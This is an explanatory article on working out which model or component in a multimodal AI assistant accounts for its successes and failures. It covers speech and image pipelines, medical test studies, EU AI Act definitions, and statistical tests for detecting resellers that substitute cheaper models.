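# Attributing abilities in AI assistants that use separate models for speech and images

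## How assistants combine separate models for speech and images

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok is a product made of several parts that share one name. The core model is a language model, a program trained to take in and produce text. It does the main reasoning, and it is what people usually mean when they name the assistant. Other models and tools, called components, may transcribe the user's speech, interpret a photo, draw a picture or speak the reply, and ordinary software passes data between the parts. Users see or hear only the result. When a spoken answer is wrong, the core model may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well from a faulty transcript produced by the speech recogniser, the component that turns speech into text. Attribution means working out which model or combination of models is responsible for a success or failure, and it depends first on how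 the parts fit together.

Five arrangements are common, and an example shows how they differ. A person at a bus stop photographs the timetable, on which someone has crossed out the 22:40 in the Saturday column with a red pen, and asks aloud, in a doubtful voice, "The ten-forty is still running?"

### Cascades

A cascade is a chain of models joined by text. The speech recogniser transcribes the question, the language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. For the photo, an image reader writes a caption or copies out any lettering (optical character recognition, or OCR), and the language model works from that text. Each join is a text handoff, meaning that only text passes to the next model, and whatever the text leaves out is lost to every later model.

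ChatGPT's first voice mode was a cascade. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), its core model received no information about tone, multiple speakers or background noise, and could not produce laughter, singing or expressed emotion. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), also lists pacing among the cues that cascades ignored. In the bus stop example, the transcript loses the doubt in the speaker's voice, and if the recogniser also drops the question mark, the language model receives a statement that the bus is running. Sarcasm is harder still, because the melody and rhythm of speech can reverse the meaning of the words, as *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper adds that errors can compound as they pass from one model to the next.

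In these tests of small models, the losses mainly affected tasks that depend on how something is said. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) compared a plain cascade, built from the recogniser Whisper, the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 and a synthesiser, with models that take in sound directly. The cascade did about as well overall as two of them, GLM-4-Voice and MiniCPM, and fell clearly behind only on questions that depended on stress and tone. *AzeroS* (2026) reports results for one model family on VoiceBench, a test made of spoken instructions. Qwen2.5 scored 77.52 when given the instructions as text, a cascade scored 76.05, and AzeroS, a related model that takes in sound directly, scored 72.91. On AIR-Bench, where emotion and speaking style matter, the cascades did poorly and the direct models did well. The sizes of these gaps may not carry over to the largest assistants.

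Passing a picture on as text tends to lose its layout, position and colour. OCR on the timetable might return a string of times without the columns or the red line. The loss depends largely on what the image reader was told to report. *OmniCaptioner* (2025) uses an OCR prompt that requests only the text in a readable format, and another prompt that explicitly requests font, size, colour, background and layout. Someone has to choose between such prompts, often before knowing what the user will ask.

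Even a long description of an image leaves things out. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) checked generated descriptions against the 80 kinds of object labelled in a standard photo collection and found a 69% match by exact name. The true match is probably somewhat higher, since a caption containing "sofa" would miss the label "couch". The captioning tool in *OctoTools* (2025), a framework for giving language models tools, comes with a warning about mistakes in counting, in the attributes of objects and in the relations between them. Industrial systems for search, recommendation and multi-step tasks still give the language model captions or OCR text instead of the pixels, according to *CaptionQA* (2025).

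### Encoders joined to a language model

In a second arrangement, an encoder converts the picture or sound into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, rather than into text. A small connector then converts the embeddings into the form that the language model uses internally for words. The language model, here called the backbone, processes them together with the user's text. *EAServe* (2026) gives Whisper as a typical audio encoder. Whisper was also the recogniser in the cascade above, so finding it in a product does not show that the product passes text from the audio to the language model.

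This route preserves more of a photo than a caption does. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) divided each training image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which gives the backbone 256 units to process. Information about columns and red ink can therefore reach the backbone, but fine print is more likely to be lost. Before testing their models, the researchers doubled the width and height of the images, which gives 1,024 units, because reading text and charts needs the extra detail. A model of this kind could detect the red line in the timetable and still misread the digits under it.

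Embeddings of speech can also carry tone. Many models that take them as input still write their answer as text, which a separate synthesiser then speaks. *FireRedChat* (2025) calls this design "semi-cascaded". FireRedChat's synthesiser also receives the user's original speech, so the emotional tone of the question can affect the spoken reply without passing through the text.

### Native multimodal models

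A native multimodal model is a single trained model that takes in images or sound directly, without first converting them to text. Some can also produce images or sound. OpenAI built GPT-4o in 2024 as a single network for text, vision and audio, and Google now offers Gemini 3.8 Live, which answers in speech. According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, developers can turn on a setting that adapts the reply's style to the user's tone. In the bus stop example, the doubtful question and the marked-up timetable would both enter the same network.

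This arrangement is not sharply separated from the previous one. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does not call a system "native" if it attaches ready-made encoders to a frozen language model, meaning one whose parameters no longer change. It uses the term for models in which encoders feed a jointly trained backbone and for models that put every kind of input into one shared space from the start. A tester who reads "native" in an announcement learns that the model receives input without an intermediate transcript or caption, but learns little else about how the model is built.

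A model that receives speech directly may still not use all the information in it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that some speech models held acoustic information internally but left most of it unused. An assistant built on a native speech model can also still use transcripts. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company's report on safety testing, describes a moderation classifier that runs on transcripts of what the user and the model say. A transcript on the screen is therefore not evidence that the core model worked from one, and when a reply is blocked, the classifier may have blocked it.

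### Image generators called as tools

Suppose the person at the bus stop now asks for a clean copy of the timetable. In many products, the core model writes a prompt and sends it to an image generator, a separate model that produces the pixels. xAI's *Image Generation Tool*, a guide for developers, describes how the company's core model, Grok, determines when to call the generator, writes the prompt and sets the picture's proportions.

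This handoff can add details as well as lose them. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The core model revises the prompt so that the otter is clearly the one wearing the scarf, which the user had left ambiguous. It also makes both animals cute and friendly and adds a heartwarming style, neither of which the user requested. Information about position suffers most, because it is hard to describe in words where forty times should go in a grid. An and colleagues note that spatial relations are hard to keep consistent in the older workflow, where a language model writes prompts for a standalone generator. Both companies' tools also accept images as input, which helps when editing an existing picture.

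Image generators work by two main methods. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture remains. An autoregressive model predicts a picture as a sequence of tokens, units comparable to pieces of words, much as a language model predicts text. Either method can be used inside an assistant's core model or in a separate generator. OpenAI (2025) described its DALL·E generator as a diffusion model and the image generation built into GPT-4o as autoregressive. The first DALL·E was also a standalone generator, but it predicted tokens, as *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) recounts. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) lists systems that run diffusion inside the same network that handles text. It also lists others, such as Qwen-Image, in which a vision-language model feeds embeddings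 to a separate diffusion model, so a separate generator may receive more than text.

### Front-end models that delegate

In the fifth arrangement, delegation, a front-end model talks with the user, sends some questions to another model, and relays the answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes questions that need web search or longer reasoning to another model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. In the bus stop example, the front end would hear the doubtful tone, say it was checking, and pass on a request about Saturday's service.

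Developers can put an existing text workflow behind the front end, according to OpenAI's *Voice agents*. The system then still hands off text, but at a later step, so doubt in the speaker's voice reaches the second model only if the front end puts it into words. Similarly, the second model might receive a photo itself or only a description of it. Delegation is hard to recognise from outside. Google sells a version of Gemini 3.8 Live that reasons in the background while the session continues, all under one model name, so small talk during a pause does not prove that a second model is involved.

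### Why developers split the work

Speed can be a reason for or against using separate models. The models in a cascade run one after another, so their delays add up. OpenAI reported average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4 in its early voice mode, compared with 0.32 seconds for GPT-4o. Delegation avoids most of that wait because the audio doesn't have to pass through the slow model. In the design that Uberti and Malkani describe, a slow search delays its own result but not the conversation.

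Reusing a finished image encoder spares a developer the expense of training one. Brown and colleagues count 40 billion pairs of images and text in the training of SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder. They also tested whether reuse improves quality, training every part from scratch with backbones of up to 6.4 billion parameters. With total computation held equal, an encoder trained jointly with the backbone matched encoders trained beforehand. When they excluded the computation used for the earlier training, more of that training improved object recognition but not answers to questions about images. At least at these sizes, the case for ready-made encoders is mostly economic.

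Separate parts are also easier to inspect and replace. OpenAI recommends a cascade to developers who want to store the transcript or run policy checks before anything is spoken. A company can also update each part on its own schedule. OpenAI's documentation pairs the core model GPT-6 Astra with an image generator called GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, which has its own safety report, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. OpenAI shut down an older generator, gpt-image-1, on October 23, 2026, and plans to replace the model behind GPT-Live as newer ones appear. An assistant can therefore get better at drawing, or at answering spoken questions, without any change to its core model.

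### The gap runs in two directions

A product can fall short of its core model when its components are updated on different schedules. When GPT-Live arrived in July 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that ChatGPT's previous voice mode had run on a model from the GPT-4o era, so its knowledge was equally old. Anyone who had used that voice mode to judge OpenAI's best model that summer would have been judging a much older one. The AzeroS figures show a milder shortfall, in which a model scored almost five points lower on speech than a related model did on the written text.

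A product can also do things its core model cannot. *SeeingEye* (2025) pairs a text-only language model with a separate image reader, which is instructed to describe what is visible and to preserve blanks, typos and line breaks without interpreting them. The combined system can answer questions about pictures, which the language model cannot process alone. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) adds reasoning and live web search to image generation, so a correct fact in the finished picture may have come from a search.

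Both gaps can occur in a single exchange. If the assistant at the bus stop misses the doubt in the question but reads the red line correctly, the error may come from a speech recogniser and the correct reading from an image reader, with neither result due to the core model.

### Degrees of separation

Models can be separate in some ways but not others. Developers may train an encoder and a backbone together and then run them on different machines. EAServe runs the encoder and the language model on separate pools of processors that grow and shrink independently. *A Matter of Stages* (2026) describes systems that divide the work further, with one group of processors encoding the image, another processing the prompt and a third generating the words of the answer. The last two groups run the same language model, so nobody would credit them with different abilities.

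Parts with different origins can also end up inside what users and developers treat as one model. For example, developers may put an encoder trained years earlier for another purpose, unchanged, in front of a new backbone. Brown and colleagues moved the vision-only parameters into the first layers of the backbone, where they did about as well as a separate encoder. Removing these parameters made answers to questions about images worse, and enlarging the backbone by the same number of parameters did not make up for the loss. Their model has a part devoted to vision, but testers cannot read what that part passes on the way they can read a transcript or an image prompt.

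## Deciding which system a claim is about

Suppose the assistant at the bus stop replies that the 22:40 bus is running on Saturday, although someone has crossed it out in red. The error is some evidence against the product. It is weaker evidence about the core model, which may never have received any information about the red line, and weaker still about AI in general, since another product might have read the photo correctly. A tester has to decide what the test should show before asking which part failed.

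### Three kinds of claim

A product claim is about how well the whole assistant serves its users. A test of the claim should use the same app, subscription plan and form of input as those users, and make the kinds of requests they make. For example, if travellers speak to the assistant and send it photos, testing it with typed questions is not enough.

A core-model claim is about what the language model can do once it has the information the task requires. Testers usually send the input straight to the model through an API, the interface other software uses to call it. For the bus stop, they would type out the question and the timetable, including the crossing-out. They still choose the instructions and tools, so they need to report those too.

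A best-combination claim describes the most that anyone could achieve with the models and tools now available. Risk assessments need this kind of claim because a person who wants help with a cyberattack can type instead of speaking, swap one model for another, add tools and keep trying. Testers therefore have to search for strong combinations. One success proves that a combination can do the task, but failures show only that the attempts made so far did not work. When OpenAI assessed the risk of GPT-Live, whose voice model can pass work to a stronger one, it faced the question of what the best combination could do.

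### Different scores for the same patients

Two studies of medical triage show why a score that tests one kind of claim does not establish whether another is true. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on symptoms and how soon to see a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product through its web interface over three days that month and named its model as GPT-5 mini in thinking mode. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and made 16 variants of each, changing details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each variant. Four of the descriptions were clear emergencies, either severe asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 33 of the 64 responses to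 these emergencies, the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same descriptions to six models through APIs, with the original prompt. On the four emergencies, the models chose too low a level in 8 of 48 responses (16.7%), compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. This difference does not show that the product makes its core model perform worse, because GPT-5 mini was not among the six models and the API tests used only one variant of each description. On that variant, ChatGPT Health itself made one error in four. Across all 60 descriptions, the product scored 80.0% and the six models averaged 81.8%.

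The models' scores also depended on how they had to answer. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the descriptions as patients' messages and let the models reply in ordinary prose, the under-triage rate for the four emergencies rose to 50.0%. In each of these "misses", the model had recommended same-day care, which counted as the 24-to-48-hour category. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, the rate fell to 20.8%. Even a claim about the core model therefore needs to come with the question format and scoring method.

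Neither study set out to find the best combination, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a small extension that is relevant. When they added an instruction to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how urgently the patient needed care, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, compared with 81.7% on the original prompt. This was a single run, and the patients' wording had also changed, but it suggests that the model can do better than the lower score. With the same instruction, two Claude models did slightly worse with extended thinking than without it, so testers cannot find the best combination just by turning every setting up.

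### Judging a core model by a weak component

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that in April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, remarked that many people were judging AI by free or outdated products. He said OpenAI's free voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions", such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, while the company's best paid coding system, Codex, could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. People who had seen only one of these were talking past people who used the other. Willison (2026), who estimated the voice model's age by asking for its knowledge cutoff, thought that users naturally expect the smartest AI to be the one they can talk to. The developer Pike explains in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* that the voice AI often isn't the smartest, because spoken replies have to come quickly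 and voice products therefore generally use rather small models.

Karpathy's comparison does not measure how much the voice mode loses, because Codex also had tools, an hour to work and a very different task. Karpathy thought the task itself mattered. Training works especially well where software can check the result, as with code, so even the strongest models had improved less at everyday advice. To isolate the effect of the voice mode, a tester would have to ask the stronger model the car wash question in writing. OpenAI has since introduced GPT-Live, so Karpathy's remark no longer describes ChatGPT's current voice product.

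El Natour, Abou Alfa and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, tested five free chatbots on 119 practice questions in early 2025. Grok scored 91.6% and DeepSeek 72.3%. DeepSeek's website accepted pictures, but the product could not process them, so it got none of the 23 image questions right. On the 96 text questions, DeepSeek answered 86 correctly and Grok 88. A reader who saw only the totals might infer a 19-point gap in medical reasoning, but the gap on text questions was about two points. For a student choosing a study aid for the whole exam, though, 72.3% was the right figure to use.

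### Crediting a core model with a component's skill

Users of a combined system such as SeeingEye can easily make the opposite error with images and think that its text-only language model can see.

About six months after the exam study, Asiri, Ishaqui and colleagues (2026) uploaded 138 medical images to the free websites of three chatbots for *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy*. DeepSeek now named the correct diagnosis from the image alone in 42 cases. The researchers reported this as the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2, the name shown on the website. That name does not show how the image reached the core model. The model might have taken in the image directly, or another component might have given it a description of the image or just any text that appeared in it.

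When Asiri and colleagues added a short patient history, DeepSeek's score rose from 30.4% to 75.4%, the largest gain of the three. That would fit a capable language model paired with a weak image reader. But some histories may have given the diagnosis away without the image, and the cases came from a published textbook that the models might have seen in training. The study supports a claim about how well free users of these websites would have done with textbook cases in September 2025, but it does not show which model recognised what was in the images.

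*Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions* (Requena, Rizzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies its systems even less precisely, as the latest versions of "ChatGPT 4.0" and DeepSeek. The researchers uploaded 218 exam questions as PDFs through a browser, each with one picture, table or graph. ChatGPT scored 72.9% and DeepSeek 65.1%. Without the visual material, the scores were 74.3% and 68.3%, not significantly different from the scores with it. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had relied almost entirely on the written cases.

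They also wrote that DeepSeek "excelled" in microscopic and radiographic images. DeepSeek did better on these than on most other categories, but it scored 72.4% on X-rays and scans, where ChatGPT scored 75.9%, and both may have answered many of those questions from the written case alone. Given only the visuals and the answer options, both chatbots got just under half the questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Some part of each product probably used the visuals, but for a table that part could have been plain OCR. The study can support a comparison of two websites given these PDFs in spring 2025, but not a ranking of language models at reading X-rays.

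Naming the exact model does not help if a study omits how the images reached it. *A comparative study on DeepSeek and ChatGPT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the dated version of its OpenAI model, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Nine clinicians rated that model's and DeepSeek-R1's analyses of one case of Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. For "imaging interpretation" they gave DeepSeek 7.11 out of 10 and GPT-4o 6.00. The methods section does not specify whether the models received the scans or a radiologist's written report. If they received a report, the rating measures how well they reasoned about text. Both models could also search the web. The ratings show that the nine clinicians preferred one written analysis to the other, but not whether either model can read a scan.

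### Why users may not need the distinction

If ChatGPT Health tells someone with a dangerous asthma attack to wait a day, the advice is equally harmful whether the fault lies in the core model, the company's instructions or the software around them. When a claim is about the product, the failure therefore counts in full, even if the core model does better elsewhere.

This argument requires a test that resembles actual use. The prompt in the ChatGPT Health study required the product to choose a level of urgency even if it would normally ask questions first. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let their six models answer freely, 37% of the answers included a question for the patient, and 60% made going to an emergency department depend on information that the model did not have. A real patient could have replied, so the 33 failures are evidence about the product under exam conditions, and the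 failure rate in ordinary conversations could be higher or lower.

Attribution matters more to the people who have to fix the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied a banner that links to a US suicide crisis line, which the platform displays separately from the core model's reply. One patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. Replacing the core model might improve the written advice without making the banner more reliable. Another company that built a product on the same model would have to supply its own safeguard.

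### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act separates models from products because it places duties on the providers of both. Article 3(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be used in many different systems. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

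CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, classifies ChatGPT's language model as a general-purpose model, and the model together with the interface OpenAI built around it as an AI system. The European Commission similarly considers AI agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model, to be systems because they usually have an interface.

Under Article 3(3), a provider may be the developer of a model or of a system. If a company builds an assistant on another company's model, it is responsible for the system, and the model's developer is responsible for the model. A company that makes both has both sets of duties, because the rules for models still apply once a model is part of a system. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to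 make it misbehave. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test the system. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so a general assistant is not automatically high-risk.

A provider of a high-risk medical assistant cannot rely only on the model developer's evaluation. A recogniser that only transcribes speech probably lacks the generality that Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act requires of a general-purpose AI model, so its errors would be tested mainly as part of the system. A claim about what the best combination of components can do has no exact counterpart in the Act's definitions, because a user may assemble that combination from several companies' products.

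### A record for each test

Published tests often omit the details readers need to tell which claim they support. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies found in an October 2023 search. All but one gave too little information to identify the model, and only 39.4% gave the date of the test. Practice is still uneven. *Artificial intelligence in orthodontics* (2026) found inconsistent reporting of model releases and dates in its field. By contrast, *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* (2026) describes a plan, made in advance, to record model identifiers, access routes and dates, following CHART, a reporting guideline for chatbot studies.

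Testers often cannot recover these details later. Kapoor, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, compared answers from a paid ChatGPT account, with reasoning switched on, and from free Gemini and Copilot accounts. They called these "platform configurations", since the displayed names need not identify a fixed model. They reported that they had not kept screenshots, exact times or a record of whether web browsing was on. Dates matter especially in long studies. Mukadam, Suresh and Jacobs (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Simulation*, studied medical students practising conversations with ChatGPT's voice mode between November 2024 and March 2025, long enough for a provider to change the model partway through.

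The record below covers the minimum for any test. The last column fills it in for the ChatGPT part of the dental study.

| Entry | What to write down | ChatGPT test by Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Product | App or website, with any special mode | ChatGPT in a browser, Thinking mode on |
| Date | Day and time of each session | Late April 2026; exact times not kept |
| Plan | Free, paid or API access | Paid subscription |
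| Input route | Text, speech, image or file, and what reached the core model, if known | Text |
| Models known or inferred | Displayed name, other models involved, and the evidence for each | Displayed as ChatGPT-5.5; underlying version unverified |
| Tools allowed | Web search, code, memory and so on | Memory off; browsing status not kept |
| Claim made | Product, core model or best combination | Product: quality of one answer to each of 20 patient questions |

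## Finding out which models a product used

A test record needs to list the models that ran and the evidence for each, but companies rarely disclose every model in a consumer product. The usual evidence, from strongest to weakest, is the developer's documents, records returned by an API, marks in generated files, the product's behaviour under test, and the assistant's answers to questions about itself.

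This order assumes that the company is honest. A reseller that passes off a cheap model as an expensive one also controls the documents and records, so customers must rely mainly on behavioural tests. Most of those tests were designed to detect this kind of substitution, which affects how well they work on an ordinary app.

### Developers' documents

A developer's documents can describe parts of a product that leave no trace in the output. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* listed three voice options in late October 2026. Live runs on GPT-Live-1.1 or, for Free and Go users, on a version called GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. Standard transcribes speech before generating a response, so it is a cascade. The page does not name Standard's core model or the model behind Advanced, the older real-time option.

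Documents also go out of date, and two pages from the same company can contradict each other. In a forum post, *Question regarding the image generation models Responses API*, a developer quoted two OpenAI pages about the Responses API, which lets software call a core model together with tools. One page listed two image generators as supported and a third, gpt-image-1.5, as coming later, while the other page already included the third. Testers should save a dated copy of any page they rely on and check whether it covers the app or only the API. They should take the same care with system cards, which describe a product at release, because the company may change its parts later.

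### Records from an API

An API reply usually comes with a structured record, which may include the name of the core model, any tools it called and the number of tokens used. Unlike a help page, this record describes the tester's specific request. An entry for an image tool shows that the core model passed the job to that tool, and OpenAI's entries also include the core model's rewritten prompt.

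The record may still not name the component. In a forum thread titled *Responses API*, a developer who wanted to bill customers for pictures wrote that OpenAI's record gave token counts but not the image generator used. Prices differed widely between generators, so the developer could not work out the cost. The developer asked whether each core model always used the same generator, such as GPT-5.5 always calling gpt-image-2. Another user replied that developers could choose the generator in the request, but that the record of the image call included neither the model's name nor its usage. The sample record in OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide from about the same time, also has no field for the generator's name.

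This has only partly changed. By August 2026 OpenAI was telling developers to name the generator in the tool's settings. On September 9, APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, requested gpt-image-2.5-flare this way and received a picture. The record listed the quality, size, background and revised prompt but still no model name, so developers could not use it to confirm that the generator they chose had run. A reseller's documentation is a weaker source than OpenAI's own, and OpenAI may have changed the record since. When the choice of generator matters, APIYI recommends calling the separate Image API, where the developer names the generator directly and no core model comes between the request and the picture.

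Token counts can also be misleading. In one example from APIYI, a request that produced a 1122 by 1402 pixel picture used 2,347 input tokens and only 74 output tokens. That is far too few to encode such a picture, so the figure presumably covers only the core model's text. APIYI charged a flat fee of about $0.20 per picture, so the price didn't help identify the models either.

### Marks in generated files

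Two kinds of marks can show where a picture or recording came from. C2PA metadata, also called Content Credentials, is a signed statement of origin attached to the file. Google's SynthID is a watermark hidden in the picture or sound itself. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had adopted SynthID and improved its metadata. OpenAI also launched a website that checks whether an image came from ChatGPT, the OpenAI API or Codex. In July it extended the watermark and the checking tool to audio from GPT-Live.

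These marks are most useful when a company does not disclose its supplier. If an independent travel app produces a clean copy of the bus timetable and OpenAI's tool recognises the image, the app very probably used an OpenAI generator, though the result does not show which one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that a provider can use the same text watermark for several models. SynthID by itself no longer points to Google because, according to Indicator, OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs are also adopting it.

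A mark is also evidence only about the step that produced the file. If GPT-Live passes a question to a stronger model and speaks the answer, the watermark in the audio reveals nothing about the stronger model. Similarly, a mark on a picture doesn't show who wrote the prompt or whether the facts in the picture came from a web search.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a company's model did not make the file. The file may have been made before the company adopted the watermark, or it may be in a format the checking tool does not support. Metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot, and Indicator notes that some websites claim to remove SynthID.

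### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Researchers developed most behavioural tests for API customers who suspect that a service is running a different model from the one they pay for. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference, which is a trusted copy of the named model. A single pair of answers proves little because a language model's answers vary partly at random, so the tester has to collect many answers from both and compare how often each one occurs.

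Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave an early version of such a test. They took 25 passages of 100 characters from Wikipedia in five languages and had models continue each one for up to 50 tokens. They collected an average of ten continuations per passage from each source, or 250 in total. To compare two continuations of the same passage, they counted the positions where both had the same token. Write that count as k, with x and x′ for two continuations from the reference and y and y′ for two from the service. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, is then:

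MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Suppose two continuations from the reference match at 12 positions on average, and so do two from the service. If both sources run the same model, a continuation from each should also match at about 12 positions, and the statistic is close to zero. If these cross-matches average only 7, the statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 7) = 10. To check whether chance could produce a value that large, the tester can shuffle the continuations between the two groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

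In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% when the only change was a watermark or quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. Replacing the model with a different one was easier to detect. Even in a harder version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens, Gao and colleagues detected every such swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75%. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. A flag meant the answers differed from those of the model Meta had published, which quantisation or different settings could have caused. Some services differed from the published model about as much as an entirely different model would.

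Cai and colleagues showed that a provider could evade the test by mixing models. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model and the rest from the original, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. They found that comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each token works better, but the tester needs a copy of the model to run and a service that reveals the probabilities. They also considered secure hardware that can certify which model is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the text produced per second by less than 3%, but providers would have to adopt it voluntarily.

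### Newer tests

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated unofficial resellers of well-known models using LLMmap, a program that asks a service a set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 services tested failed this check. Two services sold as GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights.

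Zhang and colleagues also checked the methods on six services they set up themselves, three honest and three running a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services in 3% of trials and missed a substitute in 5%. The MMD test had a false alarm rate of 4.67% and a miss rate of 18.67%. It probably missed more because a substitute can produce text that is statistically similar to the original's.

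Two newer methods need only short answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used questions about obscure numerical facts, perhaps the height of a little-known hill. It kept only questions that the reference model answered the same way each time, even if the answer was wrong, because another model is unlikely to make the same mistake. When asked again, the reference models repeated 84% to 93% of their answers, while other models matched 44% to 79% of those answers. Common facts separated the models less well, since most models get them right.

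The researchers then counted how many of a service's answers differed from the stored ones and calculated how likely that many mismatches would be if the service were running the reference model. The method detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services. It flagged seven of 28 services on six commercial platforms.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on each model's tendency to favour certain options when asked to pick a random number, letter or colour. The tester sends the service five such prompts, 50 times each, for a total of 250 requests. Collecting the reference answers for comparison takes 5,000 requests, but the tester can store and reuse those answers.

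For each prompt, a chi-squared test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sources had the same preferences. The overall test then averages tan[π(½ − p)] over the five prompts. A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing, while 0.001 contributes about 318, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the average is about 64, which converts to a combined p-value of about 0.005. For the four models on which Miao and colleagues studied cost, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost at most five cents per run.

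Other methods try to identify the model or measure how often a provider substitutes another one. *DistDNA* (2026) matched sets of answers to 106 known services and was right in 208 of 212 cases, but such a method can only choose among services already in its collection. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute. A dishonest provider may be able to adapt to such tests, and *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines the risk that a provider disguises a weaker model's fingerprint.

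### Why consumer apps are harder to test

All these tests work best when the tester controls the conditions. A consumer app adds instructions that the tester cannot read, and perhaps web search, memory of earlier chats and other tools. *AdaptPrint* (2026), which covers services reached through a web page as well as an API, defines a fingerprint as the result of both the model and its configuration. If a tester compares answers from ChatGPT's website with answers from the same model through the API, a difference might come entirely from OpenAI's instructions.

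Miao and colleagues measured the size of this effect by changing the settings or instructions of the same model and repeating the test 100 times for each change. GPT-6 Sol failed every time when given a neutral persona. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive to minor changes and still passed at least 69% of the tests. Fang and colleagues' method was more reliable. Across six configurations, it detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without a substitution. But an app that searches the web could look up the obscure facts, and the test would then measure the search tool.

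Collecting the answers is also slow. Each of the 250 requests should start a new chat so that earlier answers do not influence later ones. The plan's usage limit may end the test early or even change the model partway through. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* quotes OpenAI as saying that voice sessions on paid plans began with GPT-4o. The sessions switched to GPT-4o mini when subscribers used up their GPT-4o minutes. A long test would have mixed answers from both models, with no audible sign of the switch.

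Tests that compare exact wording are also harder to run on speech. OpenAI warns that voice transcripts may not match what the user or ChatGPT said, so the tester would have to record the audio and transcribe it carefully. Short answers, such as a number or a colour, reduce this problem. Even so, a tester of a consumer app can usually only narrow down the possible models.

### What assistants say about themselves

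Asking the assistant which model it is takes a few seconds, and the answer is sometimes right, because developers often train models to give their name and maker. Cai and colleagues asked several open models such questions, 500 times each. The models could give their family name and developer, but correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about details such as their size. Three non-Meta models identified themselves correctly much less often when the researchers gave them the instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI".

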